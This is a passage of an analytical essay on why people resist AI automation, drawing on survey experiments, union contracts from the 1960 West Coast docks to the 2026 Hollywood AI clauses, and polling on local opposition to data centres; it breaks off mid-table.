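Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how well people think AI performs. People at first declined to automate 70% of occupations. By this simple count, though, better and cheaper AI changed their minds about 40% of those occupations (28 percentage points). Objections of principle account for about another 17%. The remaining 43% are jobs such as baker, sports medicine physician and nuclear reactor operator. Few people think it immoral for a machine to bake bread, so something else must explain the reluctance to automate baking.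 People may worry about bakers' incomes or prefer bread made by a person.

Doubt about performance may not explain all 28 points either. The imagined AI was cheaper as well as better, so some participants may have changed their minds because they expected lower prices. The abstract doesn't mention any variation in who would keep the savings, so the results don't show which participants wanted a more accurate machine and which wanted a cheaper product. Participants also answered the two questions one after the other, so some may have guessed that their answers were supposed to change.

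The pattern across occupations is some evidence that opposition to AI is not driven by concern for the workers with the most to lose. The jobs that the public wants to protect from AI tend to pay more than others. People were ready to automate the jobs of cashiers and conveyor operators even before AI could do them well.

But the survey did not ask participants whether they would accept the automation of their own occupations, according to SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article republished by a Shanghai university. Riley expects some people to become less comfortable once automation is no longer hypothetical. About 94% favoured current AI as an aid to human workers, so few objected to AI being used in a job at all.

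### When AI enters one's own workplace

More capable AI may reassure customers but alarm workers whose jobs it can do. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of an AI language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that the videos affected support for restrictions such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If the videos increased support for restrictions, as seems likely, demonstrating better performance had the opposite effect from the one Friis and Riley found.

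The workers' views on restricting the technology changed, while their views on sharing money did not. This may reflect opposition to capability, but a worker who wants to keep a salary may also reasonably trust a restriction more than a welfare payment. Support for an automation tax could express either motive, since the revenue can also pay for compensation.

In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) had a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults read about workplaces that differed only in whether humans, AI or both monitored safety. Participants expected the work to be less satisfying and meaningful under either system with AI than under human supervision alone. The division of the gains can't explain this, because the comparison didn't change it. The participants may have doubted that the AI would keep them safe, disliked being watched by a machine, or expected to lose contact with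 a supervisor.

Experiments about regulation also show concern that goes beyond income, though they don't rule out income as a motive. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposed rules whose features varied at random. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. The result was similar for AI in policing, warfare and the workplace. However, the researchers first described the benefits and risks of each area, and job losses are one of the main risks of AI in the workplace. Some people who chose safety in that area may have been thinking of job security.

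### The same job losses with different winners

McGill University describes a 2026 study by Leonardo Baccini and colleagues in which 3,500 Americans read about a loss of 1,000 jobs, with the cause given as automation, offshoring or bankruptcy. People expected politicians to act when the cause was automation or offshoring, but they did not demand the same after a bankruptcy.

If people cared only about the workers' losses, the cause should have made no difference. If they objected specifically to machines, their reactions to offshoring should have been closer to their reactions to bankruptcy. A grievance about who gains could explain both results, because a firm that automates or moves abroad chooses to do so and expects to profit, while the owners of a bankrupt firm lose money too. But the experiment did not vary the owners' profits directly, and people may also have thought that a government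 can do less about a bankruptcy.

Varying how much of the saving reaches customers is a more direct way to change who gains. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues did this with 6,000 people in the United States and Canada in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*. They used a *conjoint experiment*, which randomly varies several features of a description to estimate how much each one matters. Each description was of either generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) or offshoring, and the effects on jobs and prices varied. In every scenario, people responded at least as strongly to prices as to jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, especially Democrats.

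An earlier experiment gives more detailed figures. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States in March 2022. Two-thirds of them saw tables describing a manufacturer that had installed new computer-based technology and cut its production costs. The tables varied the price of the product, the number of jobs and the wages. After each table, participants rated how fair the firm's decision was, from 1 to 5:

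| Outcome described | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Price unchanged | 3.19 |
| Price halved | 3.52 |
| Price unchanged, no new skilled jobs, 150 of 200 low-skilled jobs lost | 3.09 |
| Price halved, 150 new skilled jobs, 50 of 200 low-skilled jobs lost | 3.60 |

When costs fall and the price stays the same, the firm keeps the saving, at least at first, so participants can tell from the price whether customers share in the gain. Halving the price raised the rating by 0.33 points, about two-thirds of the difference between the best and worst combinations in the table. Wage cuts for the remaining low-skilled workers lowered the ratings, but pay rises for skilled workers did not raise them.

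This is the clearest experimental evidence that the division of gains changes how people judge automation, but the effect is moderate. The average rating was near the neutral midpoint for the worst combination of features, and even the best combination produced only mild agreement that the decision was fair. People might think a firm behaved fairly and still wish it had not bought the machine, so Magistro and colleagues also asked participants what they would have done as chief executive. The same features affected their answers in the same directions.

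Displaced workers may gain as little from cheaper goods as the hand-loom weavers did, so sharing the gains through lower prices may satisfy the public but leave those workers with the same grievance. The price effect also makes it more likely that low prices, and not just quality, won people over in Friis and Riley's survey.

### Offers to the workers themselves

Few experiments have offered workers a share of the gains. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) included one in an Amazon-sponsored survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. All of them read about an invented technology called Alpha. One group was told only that their employer would introduce it, another that they could give input on how to use it, and a third that they would receive a bonus if it made them more productive.

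The bonus raised workers' rating of Alpha's likely effect on their jobs by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny change. It also made them slightly more optimistic about their job security, perhaps because offering a bonus suggests that an employer plans to keep its staff. The promise of input lowered the rating of Alpha's effect by 0.03 points, which could easily be due to chance.

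Neither result is a strong test. A bonus for working faster is different from a share of what the company saves, and it does nothing for anyone the company lets go. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that participants may also have dismissed the promise of input as insignificant. Having a real say over AI use seems to matter more. In May 2026, Lünich, Keller and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with about 2,800 employees in Germany (*Opinion Monitor Artificial Intelligence. Shaping the Use of AI in the Workplace*, 2026). Whether employees could use AI at their own discretion had the largest effect on which system they preferred, and they clearly rejected compulsory use. Monitoring and the quality of the AI's output mattered less.

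The German result suggests that grievances about control are important among people who would have to work with AI, and that better performance alone would not win them over. The two experiments may have produced different results because an employee who can decline to use a tool has much more power than one whose manager promises to listen.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs also works. The study, a survey rather than a randomised experiment, asked workers whether they would give up work altogether for a guaranteed income, offered in steps of 10% of their salary. Most would leave for their current salary, but 20% would stay in their jobs even if offered 120% of it.

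Someone who earns $40,000 in the fictional call centre would be offered at most $48,000 a year not to work. The share of people who refused this highest offer hardly varied with income, at 21% of low earners, 18% of middle earners and 22% of high earners. Nearly one in four of those who valued their work for its own sake refused it.

Money would therefore probably not make up for a lost job for a sizeable minority. This does not show that they oppose AI, because the offer was about leaving a job and did not involve a machine. Some may have doubted that anyone would really guarantee the income, as the call centre workers might. Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to automate their jobs would leave for slightly less. This may be because they expected to lose the job anyway, or because pessimistic people ask for less in general.

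People can also lose money without feeling wronged. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues had 382 workers do repeated production tasks under a human manager, an AI manager or both. The AI gave lower performance ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers were no less motivated and did not feel less fairly treated. The researchers attribute this to workers reacting less emotionally to a machine's judgement. If the same happens in ordinary workplaces, a lack of complaints does not show that a company is sharing the gains fairly.

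### Why demand for redistribution is a poor measure of opposition

Political scientists have more often run the reverse experiment, telling people about job losses from automation and measuring whether this makes them want more redistribution. Baobao Zhang's *No rage against the machines* (2022) tested this with American participants and, according to Magistro and colleagues, found no evidence that a simulated automation shock increased support for redistribution or related policies. In Karen Jeffrey's 2021 British experiment, political rhetoric about such a shock made people more likely to call the resulting inequality unfair, which in turn raised support for redistribution. The way someone explains the losses may therefore affect that support more than news of the losses alone.

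Battiston and colleagues tested rival explanations in late 2024, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The results, in percentage points compared with people who read nothing, were:

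| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

Among participants who read none of the statements, 64% already wanted intervention. All three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by similar amounts. If people wanted redistribution only because they expected to lose from AI, the pessimistic statement should have raised support most. About 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% signed one.

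In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. Using generative AI improved participants' attitudes to it and did not make them feel more at risk, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. People may therefore want the government to redistribute the gains from AI without wanting to stop the technology.

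Policy preferences also seem hard to change. In Magistro and colleagues' 2022 experiment, information about costs and benefits changed how fair participants thought automation was but barely changed their support for any of the eight policies. Retraining was the most popular policy whatever participants had read. Northeastern University reports that it was also by far the most popular response in the later study of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, across party lines. But these preferences don't show that retraining would make anyone accept AI. To test that, researchers would have to promise retraining to only some participants, then compare how many in each group oppose AI.

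### Crossing capability with the division of gains

A better experiment would vary both what the AI can do and who benefits. Every participant would read about a company that introduces AI, cuts 200 jobs and saves $10 million a year. One coin toss would decide whether the AI is weak, answering routine questions from a script, or strong, handling any problem better than the staff and making its own decisions. Another would decide whether the owners keep the $10 million or a legally protected fund pays it to the displaced workers, at $50,000 each. The jobs cut and the money saved must be the same in every version, because people would otherwise expect the stronger AI to cause larger losses.

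These invented results show the percentage of people who would oppose the company's decision if each objection were the main one:

| Main objection | Weak AI, owners gain | Weak AI, workers gain | Strong AI, owners gain | Strong AI, workers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional grievance | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Performance doubt | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Fear of dangerous AI | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
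| Objection of principle or control grievance | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fear of strong AI that enriches its owners | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The last row is the main reason to cross the two changes. A researcher who changed only the AI's strength, and always let the owners gain, would see opposition double and conclude that people feared the technology. Yet sharing the money would remove the whole increase. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. Its size is the effect of sharing when the AI is strong minus the effect of sharing when it is weak:

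(60 − 30) − (30 − 30) = 30 percentage points

In the first row the same sum gives zero, because sharing reduces opposition by 30 points whatever the AI can do.

Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. In a study of 2,000 people, with 500 reading each version, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the overall effect of sharing or of strength, but about 9 points for the interaction. Such a study could easily miss a modest interaction.

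Real answers would also be less tidy than those in the table. If some people doubt that AI works and others fear that it works too well, making it stronger would win over the first group and alarm the second, so average opposition might not change. Varying the AI's accuracy separately from its freedom to act would help reveal this. Giving staff a vote in some versions would separate complaints about a lack of control from objections of principle. The researchers should also ask participants whether they believe the fund would pay out.

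None of the experimenters named so far varied both what AI can do and who gains from it in the same experiment. Lünich and colleagues came close by varying the quality of the AI's output along with employees' discretion and workload, but their summary mentions no change in who receives the savings. Researchers could easily adapt Friis and Riley's survey by telling half the participants that owners keep the savings and the other half that displaced workers receive them. The answers would be most informative for jobs such as baker, which many people did not want to automate even though they saw nothing immoral in doing so.

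## What unions have accepted in exchange for new machines

Most participants in these experiments risked nothing by their answers, but union members have to live with the contracts they approve. If a union accepts a machine in return for a share of the savings, its members were objecting at least partly to who would gain from it. If the union rejects every sum offered, its members may object to something that money can't fix, or the sums may have been too small.

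### The West Coast docks in 1960

Until 1960, dockworkers on the American Pacific coast worked under rules that they valued and employers considered wasteful. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes a typical crew of eight, in which four men worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. The rules limited crane loads of many goods to 2,100 pounds. They also required men to take cargo off one pallet, set it down on the pier and stack it on another pallet before loading it.

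The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had long resisted machinery but began to bargain over it in the late 1950s. In 1959 employers agreed to pay $1.5 million into a fund for the right to introduce labour-saving devices. Talks stalled the next year because the two sides could not agree on exactly what the employers were buying or on the price, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966).

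In October 1960, the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers, and the dockworkers' union signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization*. It let employers use labour-saving machinery, change working methods and stop hiring men they did not need. Where machines did the lifting, employers now needed only four men in a ship's hold. If the union disputed the crew size for a new method, the employers' number applied until the contract's disputes procedure produced a decision.

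In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of the earlier $1.5 million:

5.5 × $5 million + $1.5 million = $29 million

The fund guaranteed a minimum weekly income to men whose hours fell because of the new methods. It also paid for early retirement, retirement bonuses, and extra death and disability benefits. Employers agreed not to lay anyone off because of automation. But the income guarantee did not cover men who lost hours because trade was slow, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short.

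The employers were paying for uninterrupted work as well as for consent to the new machines. For each day that workers stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650, about one day's share of $5 million a year.

The longshoremen's willingness to sell their old rules suggests that they objected mainly to who gained from the machines. Carlsson estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, but the fund returned only about a seventh of that to them. The union's leaders may also have settled because, as Carlsson writes, they thought they could fight off the machines only for so long.

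More than a third of the members who voted rejected the agreement. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, objected that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money," conditions that an earlier generation had handed on. A bigger bonus would not have met this objection.

### Longshoremen who got nothing from the fund

The fund's benefits went only to men who were already fully registered in 1960, not to those who became full members later. *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) describes the other workers it left out. "B men" were regular dockworkers who paid union dues but had no vote, and they took the heavy, dirty jobs that full members did not want. Below them were casual workers, whom employers hired by the day. Employers' contributions depended on the tonnage that everyone handled, but by Weir's account eligible members handled little more than half of it.

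Weir was a bitter opponent of Harry Bridges, the union's president, and some of his claims need checking against the contract. The memorandum kept the 2,100-pound limit for loads that longshoremen built under the old conditions, although Weir writes that the union gave it up even for cargo that men still moved by hand. But any use of machinery to move or stow cargo counted as a change that allowed heavier loads, so an employer could easily escape the limit. Weir also cites a union bulletin's figure of a 20% rise in accidents in the first year.

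The income guarantee mattered little at first because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy. When the contract ended in 1966, the fund still held $13 million, and the union used most of it to pay $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen. A new agreement dropped the guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week and raised the retirement bonus from $7,920 to $13,000. This time 42% of full members voted against, and the agreement lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle.

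Within a few years, members needed the guarantee they had given up. Shipping containers, which cranes could move straight between ship and truck, sharply reduced the work available. In 1971 and 1972 the longshoremen closed the West Coast ports for a total of 134 days, in what was then the longest dock strike in American history. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975* (1974), they returned to work with a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for full members and 18 for B men.

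The coast's longshore contract covered about 18,000 workers in 1958 and 13,000 in 1973, though the two counts may not include quite the same groups. If employers kept their promise not to lay off registered men, much of this drop came from not replacing people who retired. The loss then fell largely on people who would otherwise have become longshoremen, and no fund compensated them.

### The East and Gulf Coast dispute of 2024 and 2025

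Dockworkers on the other side of the country belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In October 2024 they went on strike for three days and won a rise of about 62% over six years, which takes the basic hourly rate from $39 to $63. Maritime Professional's *U.S. Dockworkers Ratify New Six-year Contract* reports that, after agreeing on pay, the two sides kept arguing about automation until January 2025. They had to extend the old contract to keep the ports open while they talked, according to filings listed in the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*.

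At the contract signing, the president of the International Longshoremen's Association, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protection against automation", according to the union's *International Longshoremen’s Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* (2025). In the same announcement, the union and the employers jointly described the contract as "a framework for implementing technologies". FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that employers may introduce a limited amount of automated equipment if they also guarantee union jobs.

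| | West Coast, 1960 | East and Gulf Coasts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New machinery | Employers free to introduce it | Limited, and linked to job guarantees |
| Main gains for workers | $29 million fund and no layoffs from automation | 62% pay rise and protection for current jobs |
| Votes against | More than a third | About 1% |

A union could reject every realistic offer in exchange for new machines and still be concerned only with its members' incomes. The ILA's position sounds like opposition to what the machines can do, because even a very large pay rise did not persuade the union to let employers automate freely. But a pay rise only benefits people who still have a job. A docker who works 2,000 hours a year at $63 an hour earns $126,000. Replacing those wages for a 45-year-old until the age of 65 would cost about $2.5 million, less whatever the docker earned elsewhere, and an employer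 is unlikely to offer that.

The pay rise also makes machines more attractive to employers. A machine that replaces one docker saves $78,000 a year in basic wages at the old rate and $126,000 at the new one. Allen argued that weavers' high pay likewise made even an inefficient power loom worth developing. S&P Global (2024) reports that the rise could add $5 billion to labour costs over six years, and that terminal operators hoped higher productivity would help cover it. A larger rise therefore gave the union more reason to ask for limits on automation as well.

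Dockworkers also have to think about the next negotiation. They won their raise with a three-day strike because ships can't unload without them. If a few people in a control room could keep a port running, a strike would cost employers much less. A payment in return for automation would therefore have to make up for the lost jobs and the future raises the union could no longer win.

On the West Coast, the ILWU has let employers automate terminals since 2008 in exchange for better benefits. Employers dispute that automation eliminates jobs. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as fast at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. Ships may simply have moved to the automated terminals, in which case dockworkers elsewhere may have lost hours.

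The ILA accepted some machines when the employers tied them to jobs, which is the best evidence that its objection is largely about who gains. Some dockworkers may also want to keep work they are proud of, and the contract would look the same if they did.

### Pay, consent and credit in Hollywood

In 2023 American film and television writers and actors went on strike, partly over AI. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, and their union, SAG-AFTRA, said that the agreement ending it contained their first rules on consent and pay for AI. Both groups negotiated again in 2026. Some of their rules concern *digital replicas*, which are computer-made copies of real performers. Others concern *synthetics*, AI-generated characters that look like real people but that nobody would recognise as a particular actor. The main changes were:

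| Type of clause | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Actors negotiate their own fee when a studio uses a replica it did not make | The fee is at least an actor's normal day rate, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where a human performance would earn them |
| Consent | A studio may use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking | The studio must ask, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
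| Credit | AI cannot count as a writer | No change |
| Limits on use | Studios must notify the actors' union and bargain before using a synthetic | The synthetic must also add "significant additional value" |

The rule on credit comes from the writers' 2023 agreement, which DLA Piper (2023) summarises. The actors' rules come from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* reports that the writers also won two rules in 2023 about how they work. Studios must tell writers if material they give them includes AI output. Studios also can't force writers to use AI tools, a rule that addresses a grievance about control.

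Writing credit affects income. Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* gives the example of a writer who adapts existing material into a one-hour episode for a large streaming service. The writer gets $23,216 in first-year residuals under the old rule and $33,514 under the new one. The old rule paid less because the writer had not created the story. If studios could credit a machine as a writer, they could argue for similar cuts to the human writer's payment.

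The actors' 2026 agreement also closed some gaps in the consent rules. Studios can now make a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the agreement gives these replicas the same protection as scanned ones. Studios could already alter a performance without further consent if they stayed within what was "scripted". The new terms count only scripts that the actor received by the last day of filming the scene, so a studio can't write a new script afterwards and claim the actor agreed to it. Studios also can't use a replica during a strike if the actor could have refused the work. This protects the bargaining power that actors get from striking, which dockworkers would lose if machines kept the ports open.

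Neither the actors' union nor the Writers Guild of America won guaranteed money for AI training. If a studio is paid to let an AI company train a commercial system on performances, it must tell the actors' union and, if asked, discuss whether actors should receive anything. The Writers Guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* describes a similar rule for scripts.

### The "Tilly Tax"

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that a producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid a human actor's wage into a union fund. If an actor cost $10,000 and a synthetic performer cost $1,000 to make, the producer would pay $11,000 to use the synthetic one, which would remove any savings. Producers might still choose one for something an actor couldn't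 do.

This would have put a price on the machine, as the dock fund did in 1960, but one high enough to discourage its use. The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that synthetics were still hypothetical for the studios, which have always been reluctant to write rules for technology that nobody has used much.

The two sides agreed instead to require "significant additional value", but didn't define it. A producer has to show that a synthetic performer adds something that neither an actor nor an actor's digital replica could provide. If the union disagrees, an arbitrator can award more than the wage a human would have earned, so a studio can't assume that breaking the rule will cost only that wage.

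The union allows replicas on agreed terms but tries to keep synthetics rare, even though Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that an actor consents to a replica and gets paid for it. This suggests that the union's objection isn't mainly to the capability itself. The comparison can't separate a grievance about money from one about control, because a replica brings both pay and consent. The studios also accepted a general principle in favour of human performances, which many actors may support for its own sake.

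Advertisers accepted terms closer to the original idea. TheWrap reports that the Tilly Tax will apply to commercials. SAG-AFTRA (2025) reports that 96.90% of voting members approved a three-year advertising contract with rules on consent, pay and control over members' performances. The contract raises wages by 12.5% over its term.

### Resistance without a union

Most office workers have no union to negotiate over AI for them, and some resist on their own. Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses, ran the survey with the research firm Workplace Intelligence and presents the results alongside an argument that companies need a platform like its own.

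The figure depends on a loose definition of sabotage. According to Writer, it includes refusing to use AI, but also using unapproved AI tools and entering company information into public ones. This covers employees who break the rules because they like AI, such as someone who secretly uses a better chatbot than the one their employer bought. The figures also do not fit together well. In the same survey, 35% of employees had put confidential company information into public tools, so at least some of them did not consider this sabotage.

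Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, gives the reasons of those who admitted to it:

| Reason | Share of those who admitted sabotage |
|---|---|
| Fear that AI would take their job | 30% |
| Concern about security | 28% |
| AI reduces their creativity or value at the company | 26% |
| The company's AI strategy is poor | 26% |

These add up to 110%, so people could presumably give more than one reason. Lichtenberg calls fear of job loss their "primary motivation", but the figures do not support that. Of the 1,200 employees in the survey, about 350 admitted sabotage and about 100 of those mentioned their jobs:

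0.29 × 0.30 ≈ 9% of employees

Even these people may not have done anything to damage their employer's AI. Angelo reports that some workers tampered with performance reviews or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look bad, but does not say how many. IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI* describes an earlier Writer survey that used a similarly broad definition. A third of employees admitted sabotage in that survey too, so sabotage does not seem to be spreading.

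The survey also left out employees who did not use generative AI at work. Gallup asked a random sample of 23,717 American workers about AI in February 2026, and *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports why workers who had AI tools at work did not use them. The most common reason, at 46%, was that they preferred to keep working as they did. About four in ten said they were ethically opposed to AI, and similar numbers worried about privacy or doubted that AI could help with their work. Fewer cited fear of losing their job. Workers therefore often refuse to use AI out of principle, habit or doubts about its performance, which contracts about pay would not address.

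Organised resistance can put more pressure on employers than individual resistance. Hobsbawm saw frame-breaking as a form of bargaining, and it could work because hosiers knew what the knitters wanted. An employee who secretly produces bad work can't offer to stop in exchange for a raise without admitting to it. Open refusal is also risky, since 60% of executives in a survey by Writer planned to lay off people who would not or could not use AI. In a June 2026 survey that Lichtenberg cites, 13% of workers admitted doing a task by hand while pretending to use AI.

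### Whose objections a contract leaves out

SAG-AFTRA's members approved the 2026 agreement by 91.42%, but only 19.25% of them voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Only about 18% of eligible members voted yes, so the result doesn't show that most members support the contract. Some of those who didn't vote may have been content with it, while others may have thought voting was pointless. *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* reports that some in the union expected the new rules to do little to restrain studios. They also worried about the contract's length, because the union can't strike over synthetics until 2030.

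Union leaders answer to current members, who have reason to protect their own jobs before those of people who might join later. The B men had no vote on the 1960 agreement, and neither did people who might have become longshoremen in 1975. The ILA likewise promised in its announcement to protect "current ILA jobs". Such a contract can satisfy nearly everyone who votes on it and still give younger workers strong grounds to object to how the gains are shared.

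Contracts also depend on what a union could win and what else it needed. TheWrap considers an outright ban on AI impossible for any union to negotiate, so the lack of one does not show that actors would reject it. The writers' health fund was in trouble when they entered the 2026 talks. They accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one to get more money for the fund, and the companies agreed to pay an estimated $280 million extra. The writers' modest gains on AI may therefore mean that health insurance was more urgent, not that they had stopped worrying about AI.

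Employers can't resolve some objections to AI in a union contract. A studio can agree to pay an actor for a digital replica, but it can't stop other companies from building a superintelligence. An actor who fears superintelligence might vote for a good pay deal and still want AI development to stop.

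## Why communities oppose data centres

A town council can often refuse permission for a data centre, even though it can't stop a company from developing AI. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre construction in the United States, according to a research firm cited in *What do people know about data centers* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026).

Most people who live near a data centre will never work for the company that runs it, so they can't bargain with it over wages. They may want a share of its profits, but they can also object simply because the data centre leaves them worse off.

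### Who pays and who benefits

A data centre takes up land, makes noise and uses a great deal of electricity, often with large amounts of water for cooling. In return, the area gets some tax revenue, a period of construction work and a few permanent jobs. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of debates on the discussion site Reddit, notes that residents often consider the jobs modest compared with those from other industrial projects. It also cites a January survey of 8,512 adults by Pew Research Center (2026), which found that few Americans saw any local advantages:

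| Effect of data centres on | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% |

When a November 2025 survey asked 1,000 Americans directly about jobs, nearly two-thirds said a data centre would create long-term ones, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). But in Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), more people said they would think about higher energy or water prices (59%) than about jobs (27%).

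An invented example shows how a data centre can raise the bills of people who live miles away. Suppose an electricity company spends $600 million on power lines and substations for new data centres, and recovers the money from 500,000 households over 20 years:

$600 million ÷ 500,000 households ÷ 240 months = $5 a month, before interest

A regulator could remove this charge by making the data centres pay for the lines. Households might still pay more, because the extra demand can push up the price of the electricity itself.

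Sources disagree about how often data centres raise electricity prices. Plautz and Marshall describe a consultants' report which found that data centres had not yet raised prices nationally, but had contributed to higher prices on PJM, a grid that covers parts of the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic. Fortune (2026) reports that in most of the country, data centres have probably contributed less to price increases than storm damage and the electricity companies' own investment. Some people therefore blame data centres for increases that have other causes. Their objection is still distributional, and accurate information or a guarantee about their bills might end it.

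The tax revenue is also smaller than it looks, because many states attract data centres by exempting their servers from sales tax. A county can therefore gain from a data centre while taxpayers in the rest of the state lose. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites estimates that such tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion.

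Removing a $5 monthly charge should satisfy a resident who objects to paying it, but not one who objects to the company making billions. Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026) suggests that the first complaint is more common. The campaign group asked people which of two concerns was greater. When rising utility costs were one of the two, people chose them 64% of the time. The figure was 53% for the complaint that technology companies benefit more than the community.

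Some residents also resent having no say. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for the AI policy advocacy group ARI, lists deals made without public input among voters' concerns. The largest group, 42%, said data centres bring benefits but need stronger rules, which suggests they would accept data centres under such rules. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted communities to support it.

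### How a higher bill changes support

In January 2026, the news organisation Politico and the polling firm Public First asked 2,093 adults about a new data centre within three miles of their home. At that point 37% supported it, 28% opposed it and 36% did neither. The pollsters then asked about increases in monthly energy bills:

| Monthly increase | Support among all adults |
|---|---|
| None mentioned | 37% |
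| $5 | 23% |
| $10 | About 18% |
| $25 | About 14% |
| $50 | 12% |

RealClearPolling gives the figures for $5 and $50, and Plautz and Marshall report that support halved at $10. For $25, they report only that 39% of likely supporters of a project would still support it. If those likely supporters are the 37% who supported it at first, about 14% of all adults (0.39 × 37%) would still support it at $25, which fits the other results.

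An extra $60 a year was enough to lose well over a third of the supporters. Some may have minded subsidising a rich company more than paying the extra $60. About a third of the original supporters would have accepted paying $600 a year.

These results show how easily supporters turn into opponents, but not whether cheaper electricity would win over the 28% who were opposed before anyone mentioned bills. Testing that would require offering opponents cheaper electricity and seeing whether they change their minds.

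### What opponents would accept

In June 2026, the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked more than 3,200 adults about a local data centre "to support artificial intelligence", and 65% were opposed. It then asked the 2,642 people who were opposed or had no opinion to imagine that the company would negotiate a one-time tax rebate for every resident. They could name the amount that would make them willing to say they supported the project.

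The median amount requested was $10,000, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). That would cover an extra $5 a month for 167 years, so these people were asking for much more than protection from higher bills. They may have been putting a price on noise, lost countryside or their dislike of AI. They may also have asked for more than they would accept, as people do when bargaining.

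Another 22%, about 580 people or 18% of everyone surveyed, would accept only more than $1 million. No developer will pay that, so in practice money won't win their support. Some probably object on principle, but others may fear pollution or be attached to the place where they live. Richer people also wanted more, presumably because they need the money less. The median was $10,000 for people with household incomes under $75,000 and $50,000 for those with more than $150,000.

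The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That would still be too little for nearly half of the non-supporters, because $10,000 was the median answer.

In a poll, the think tank Third Way described data centres without the two best-known drawbacks. They would use no water and pass no electricity costs to households. Its report, *What's in It for Me*, found that 43% supported building them in their state and 41% were still opposed. Those opponents either didn't believe the description or objected to something else.

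### A promise to protect bills

President Trump offered a similar guarantee in his State of the Union speech on 24 February 2026. *POWERLESS* (2026), a case study of Loudoun County in Virginia, quotes him as saying that data centres would "produce their own electricity". Large technology companies signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" to secure their own power.

Opposition grew anyway. Public First asked about nearby developments again in August, in a poll described in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The January question concerned developments within three miles and the August one developments in people's communities, so small differences mean little:

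| Development | Support in January | Support in August |
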